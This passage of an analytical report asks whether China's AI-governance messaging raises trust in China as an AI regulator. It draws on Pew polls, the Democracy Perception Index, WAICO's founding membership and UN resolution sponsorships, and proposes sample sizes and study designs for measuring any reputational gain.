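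People's trust in China to regulate AI also varied with their feelings about AI. In Mexico, 56 per cent of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted China to regulate it, compared with 32 per cent of those who were mainly concerned. Pew found a similar pattern for trust in the EU and the United States. If the feelings cause the trust, then trust in China could rise because people became more relaxed about AI. Articles that warn of loss of control could also backfire by making readers more worried and so less trusting of every regulator, including China.

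In 19 countries, adults under 35 trusted China more than adults aged 50 and over did. The gap was especially wide in Spain, where 54 per cent of the younger group trusted China, compared with 21 per cent of the older group. In several of these countries, older people were also more likely to say they were unsure, so part of the gap reflects uncertainty rather than distrust.

Pew's wording also leaves some doubt about what people meant. Someone could trust China to regulate AI "effectively" because they admire strict control of technology companies, or because they dislike that control but think it works. In either case, they might not believe that China is careful with AI's dangers.

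The poll's date is a bigger limitation. IT-Online reports that Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and Americans in separate surveys that spring. The interviews outside the United States ended three months before the scientists issued their Shanghai statement and more than a year before Xi's speech at WAIC. The poll can serve as a baseline for later polls, but it cannot show a change in opinion by itself.

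Pew does not seem to have published a successor to its 2025 survey. Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2026 still relied on the 2025 figures, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*. In June 2026 Pew instead asked Americans whether China or the United States was more advanced in developing AI. EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* reports that 36 per cent said China and 12 per cent said the United States. Another 33 per cent were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*.

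The year before the June result, 13 per cent of Americans had trusted China to regulate AI. Together, the two results suggest that many Americans think Chinese AI is advanced but do not think China handles it responsibly. Chinese officials could be pleased with these numbers if they wanted to impress Americans with the country's technology, but not if they wanted Americans to see China as careful.

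### Why general favourability is a poor substitute

Pollsters ask people their opinion of China in general much more often than their opinion of China on AI. For *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026), Pew Research Center interviewed more than 45,000 people in 37 countries between 8 February and 13 May. Opinion of China was improving, and it was much more favourable in the emerging economies of Latin America, Africa and parts of South and South-East Asia than in the wealthier countries of Europe and East Asia.

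The same survey found that people in many countries now view China more favourably than the United States (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*). Across 20 countries, 46 per cent viewed China favourably, compared with 36 per cent for the United States (Griffiths, 2026, *China now viewed more favourably than U.S. in 20 countries*).

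The Democracy Perception Index shows a less flattering trend. The polling company Nira Data produces this annual survey for the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, a Danish organisation with no obvious reason to favour Beijing. The survey gives each country a net rating between −100 and +100. The 2025 ratings come from ScienceBlog (2025), and the 2026 ratings from Al-Monitor's *Global perceptions US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026).

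| Net rating | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | +14 | +7 |
| United States | −5 | −16 |
| Russia | −9 | −11 |

From 2025 to 2026, China's lead over the United States grew from 19 points to 23, but China's own rating halved. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that China was pulling ahead or that its reputation had suffered. Part of the fall in China's rating may be due to a change in coverage, since the 2025 survey included 100 countries and the 2026 country ratings included only 85. *Poll* (2026), by the Slovak think tank on Asian affairs CEIAS, concludes that worsening opinions of the United States have shifted the balance more than enthusiasm for China has.

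Nira Data finished its 2026 interviews on 21 April and Pew finished on 13 May. Both polls therefore measured China's popularity before Guterres praised Xi's Initiative in Shanghai and before any country signed WAICO's founding agreement.

A country can also be more popular than another overall but less trusted on AI. China rated well above the United States in the 2025 index, published that May, but ten points below it on Pew's AI question, which people answered in the same months. The two surveys covered different countries, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks, but a researcher who used the index to measure reputation on AI would have ranked the two powers in the wrong order.

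In all 25 countries, people who liked China were more likely to trust it on AI. In Turkey, 55 per cent of those with a favourable opinion of China trusted it on AI, compared with 21 per cent of those with an unfavourable one. If China's popularity in Turkey rose by 10 percentage points, and the new admirers trusted it on AI as often as the old ones, trust on AI would rise by only 3.4 points (10 × (0.55 − 0.21)). The new admirers might also have come to like China because of its cars or its quarrels with Washington, without reading anything about AI governance.

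### The founding members of WAICO

Governments' decisions look like better evidence than polls, since joining an organisation takes more effort than answering a question. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to found WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors standard-setting in China. SESEC counts Russia as an Asian member.

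| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Congo (Brazzaville), Cameroon, Senegal, Algeria | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
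| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

According to Xinhua, Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that there were 38 founding members, the same number Global Times had given in August.

SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members contain nearly half of the world's population and territory. The estimate includes China, which has about a sixth of the world's people. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy signed. India and Nigeria did not join either. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference. Many governments were therefore willing to attend without signing.

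Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, called WAICO's offer more attractive than those of most Chinese technology organisations, but wanted a broader range of countries to sign before she would say it was gaining real support. On 4 August, in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 advised Europeans to watch which states followed Serbia into WAICO. Georgia had already signed on 31 July.

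Signing the agreement also does not make a country a full member. Xinhua reported that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and Guo said that China was the first country to ratify it. None of the other founders had ratified it in the nearly four months since the ceremony.

#### What the members wanted

Some governments explained why they had joined WAICO. An Indonesian deputy minister presented it as a route to "equitable technology transfer" (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, hoped to use it to promote Russian AI abroad. *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder*, from Belarus's Ministry of Communications and Informatization, describes it as a way to combine countries' efforts to develop AI. None of these explanations mentions how carefully China manages the risks of AI. Governments rarely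 give all their reasons in public, but if they had admired China's caution, it would have been easy and polite to say so.

Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thought WAICO's attraction was the chance to obtain AI capabilities. She also thought China might seem the more predictable partner after Washington briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. A government can see China as the more predictable partner without believing that Chinese AI is safe. Blablová noted studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones.

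Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, wrote in the same collection that buyers in developing countries care more about cost and access than about small gains in performance. That favours China's open models. Schaefer thought Xi was betting that WAICO would appeal to developing countries that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules that others wrote.

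Some members already depended on Chinese equipment. Basu (2026) wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that companies such as Huawei hold critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several South-East Asian, African and Latin American countries, partly because their products are often cheaper and quicker to install. A minister whose country's network runs on Huawei equipment has a practical reason to attend meetings where China discusses technical standards. Basu also thought that American withdrawal from international work on technology had left room for China. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions. The signatures in July made that judgement out of date, but Basu's observation that these countries prefer to deal with several powers at once still fits.

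Kazakhstan signed WAICO's agreement and also belongs to Pax Silica, a 24-member, American-led group on AI and supply chains. If joining WAICO proves that Kazakhstan considers China a responsible AI power, then joining Pax Silica proves the same about the United States. Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, told reporters that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica.

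Public opinion data does not answer the question either, because Pew asked about AI in only four of the first 37 member countries. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, but not in Brazil, and all four governments signed.

The absence of other countries is just as hard to interpret. Britain and Japan are American allies, so they would probably have stayed out whatever they thought of Chinese safety rules, even though they have put more effort into AI safety than most governments and might be expected to be the first to recognise a responsible partner.

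### The sponsors of China's UN resolution

Chinese officials often cite the UN resolution of July 2024 on helping countries build up their AI capacity, which had more than 140 sponsors. Xinhua treated the sponsors as proof of Chinese leadership at the time. Its article *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) said that the decision highlighted China's "pivotal role" and that over 140 countries had said yes. However, according to the UN General Assembly's record, members adopted the resolution without a vote.

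*Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a draft in the UN General Assembly, asks for little that a government would refuse. It encourages richer countries to share knowledge, train people and transfer technology on terms that both sides accept. It says AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and mentions both the benefits and the risks of open models. It does not cover military AI or mention Xi's Initiative, so a country could sponsor it without endorsing anything that China had said about its own conduct.

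The United States was one of the sponsors of the Chinese resolution on AI, which Bloomberg (2024) called non-binding and "largely symbolic". Three months earlier, the General Assembly had adopted an American resolution on safe AI, which 123 countries sponsored, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Chinese draft reaffirms the American resolution. Because the two countries sponsored each other's resolutions, a government's sponsorship of the Chinese one does not show that it prefers China's approach to AI.

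China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role". He also criticised a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI, arguing that it was inconsistent with the resolution's call for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Most sponsors had probably not meant to take sides in that dispute, but they could not control how the main sponsor later used the broadly worded text they had supported.

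The early sponsors are more informative than the full list, because they put their names to the draft before it was clear how many others would follow. There were 27 besides China, and 14 of them had signed WAICO's agreement by the end of July 2026. Egypt, Nigeria and Qatar were among the 13 that had not, and Qatar had joined Pax Silica. So even among China's closest partners on the resolution, only about half had signed. Those that did were working with China on AI two years before WAICO existed, so it is unlikely that the 2026 coverage persuaded them to sign.

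Many governments have also supported AI projects led by countries other than China. The declaration from India's February 2026 summit has 91 signatories, according to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi AI Declaration grows to 91 signatories with 3 new nations*.

| Action | Leading country | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored the UN resolution of March 2024 | United States | 123 |
| Sponsored the UN resolution of July 2024 | China | More than 140 |
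| Endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 | India | 91, including international organisations |
| Joined Pax Silica | United States | 24 |
| Signed WAICO's agreement | China | 38 |

Broad, non-binding texts attracted far more supporters than organisations did, whichever country was leading. WAICO has 38 members, a respectable number for an organisation less than six months old, which shows that China can bring governments together on AI. Those governments may also respect China's safety policy, but their signatures don't show why they signed.

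### How many people a pollster would need

Suppose that official coverage of AI safety does work, and that it raises trust in China on AI from 27 to 30 per cent among the people who see it. The 27 per cent is Pew's median. The rise of three points is an assumption, as are the audience sizes below. To compare two percentages, researchers commonly use this formula:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

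Here n is the number of people needed in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, written as decimals. The 7.84 comes from the conventional choice of a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With 0.27 and 0.30, the top of the fraction is about 3.19 and the bottom is 0.0009, so each group needs about 3,550 people.

Measuring the coverage's effect is affordable if the researcher can show it to one group and keep it from the other. It becomes very expensive in a national poll, because most respondents will never have seen the coverage. If the coverage produced a 3-point rise among people who saw it, but only 5 per cent of the public did, the national figure would rise by 0.15 points, from 27 to 27.15 per cent.

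| Share of the public that saw the coverage | Rise in the national figure | People needed in each of two polls |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 points | 3,550 |
| 50% | 1.5 points | 14,000 |
| 20% | 0.6 points | 86,000 |
| 5% | 0.15 points | 1.4 million |

Pew's 2025 samples outside the United States averaged about 1,180 people per country. Two polls of that size could reliably detect a rise of about five points, though in practice the samples would need to be somewhat larger because pollsters have to correct for people who do not answer. If Pew repeated its question and found no change, the coverage could still have persuaded a small audience.

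A larger sample would not show what caused the rise. Even with 1.4 million people in each poll, a rise of 0.15 points could come from a popular Chinese chatbot, an unpopular American tariff or any other event between the two polls.

### Studies that could measure a reputational gain

An experiment that assigns real articles to readers at random would separate the articles' effect from other influences, such as people's opinions of Washington or their experience of Chinese products. The researchers should draw the articles at random from everything an official outlet published on AI governance over a year, so that they don't test only the most persuasive pieces.

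Researchers would need at least three groups in each country. One would read about China's AI safety policy, another about an unrelated Chinese success such as high-speed rail, and the third about a topic unrelated to China. If the rail article raised trust in China on AI as much as the safety article did, the safety message would have had no effect beyond that of good news about China in general. At 3,550 people per group, the study would need about 10,650 people in each country. The researchers should also use Pew's question about all three regulators, to see whether the articles raised trust in China or in regulators generally.

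The experiment would depend on participants reading roughly as they do at home and not guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The result would apply only to people who read the articles, and outsiders rarely know how many do.

A study of real audiences would avoid some of this artificiality. If a newspaper in Nairobi agreed to print Xinhua's reports, for example, researchers could survey its readers before the first report appeared and again a year later, and do the same with readers of a similar newspaper that had no such agreement. If trust in China on AI rose from 27 to 32 per cent among the first newspaper's readers and from 27 to 30 per cent among the other's, the researchers would attribute two points of the five-point rise to the reports and the other three to events that affected both groups.

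This calculation assumes that, without Xinhua's reports, opinion in the two groups of readers would have changed by the same amount. That may be wrong if, for example, the newspaper signed the agreement because its owner was doing more business with China, since its own journalists might then have become friendlier to China too. The researchers could poll several times before the agreement starts to see whether opinion in the two groups was already diverging. They could also measure trust in the EU to regulate AI, which should change by the same amount in both groups if Xinhua's reports about China explain the difference in opinion.

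They would also need a good record of who saw which reports, because people often misremember where they read something. Website logs would be more reliable than memory, if readers agreed to share them. If readers discussed the reports with people in the comparison group, the effect would look smaller than it was.

A researcher could apply the same method to an ordinary sample of the public by comparing people who saw the coverage with people who did not. If 5 per cent had seen it, and people's answers in the two rounds were moderately consistent (a correlation of 0.5), the study would need roughly 38,000 people to detect an effect of three points. That is a very large survey, but far smaller than two national polls of 1.4 million. This study would be less convincing than the newspaper study because people who seek out Chinese news differ from those who don't.

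AI researchers and former heads of state may matter more to Beijing than the general public. Xiaomeng Lu, writing for DigiChina, pointed to the more than 200 of them who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. She argued that China's leaders have a growing incentive to show such people that they share their concerns, especially in markets where Chinese companies want customers. Pew's poll includes almost nobody like them, and they are too few for large experiments. With 200 people in each group, a researcher could reliably detect only a rise of about 13 points or more, so long interviews would probably reveal more.

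Interviews would also help researchers understand why governments signed WAICO's agreement, and so would the ratification process. Where parliament has to approve the agreement, ministers will have to say what their country expects to gain. Researchers could compare how often ministers mention training, cheap models, independence from Washington and China's record on safety. Ministers can still conceal their motives, but opposition members may press them on whether China can be trusted with AI, which nobody had to answer at the signing ceremony in Shanghai.
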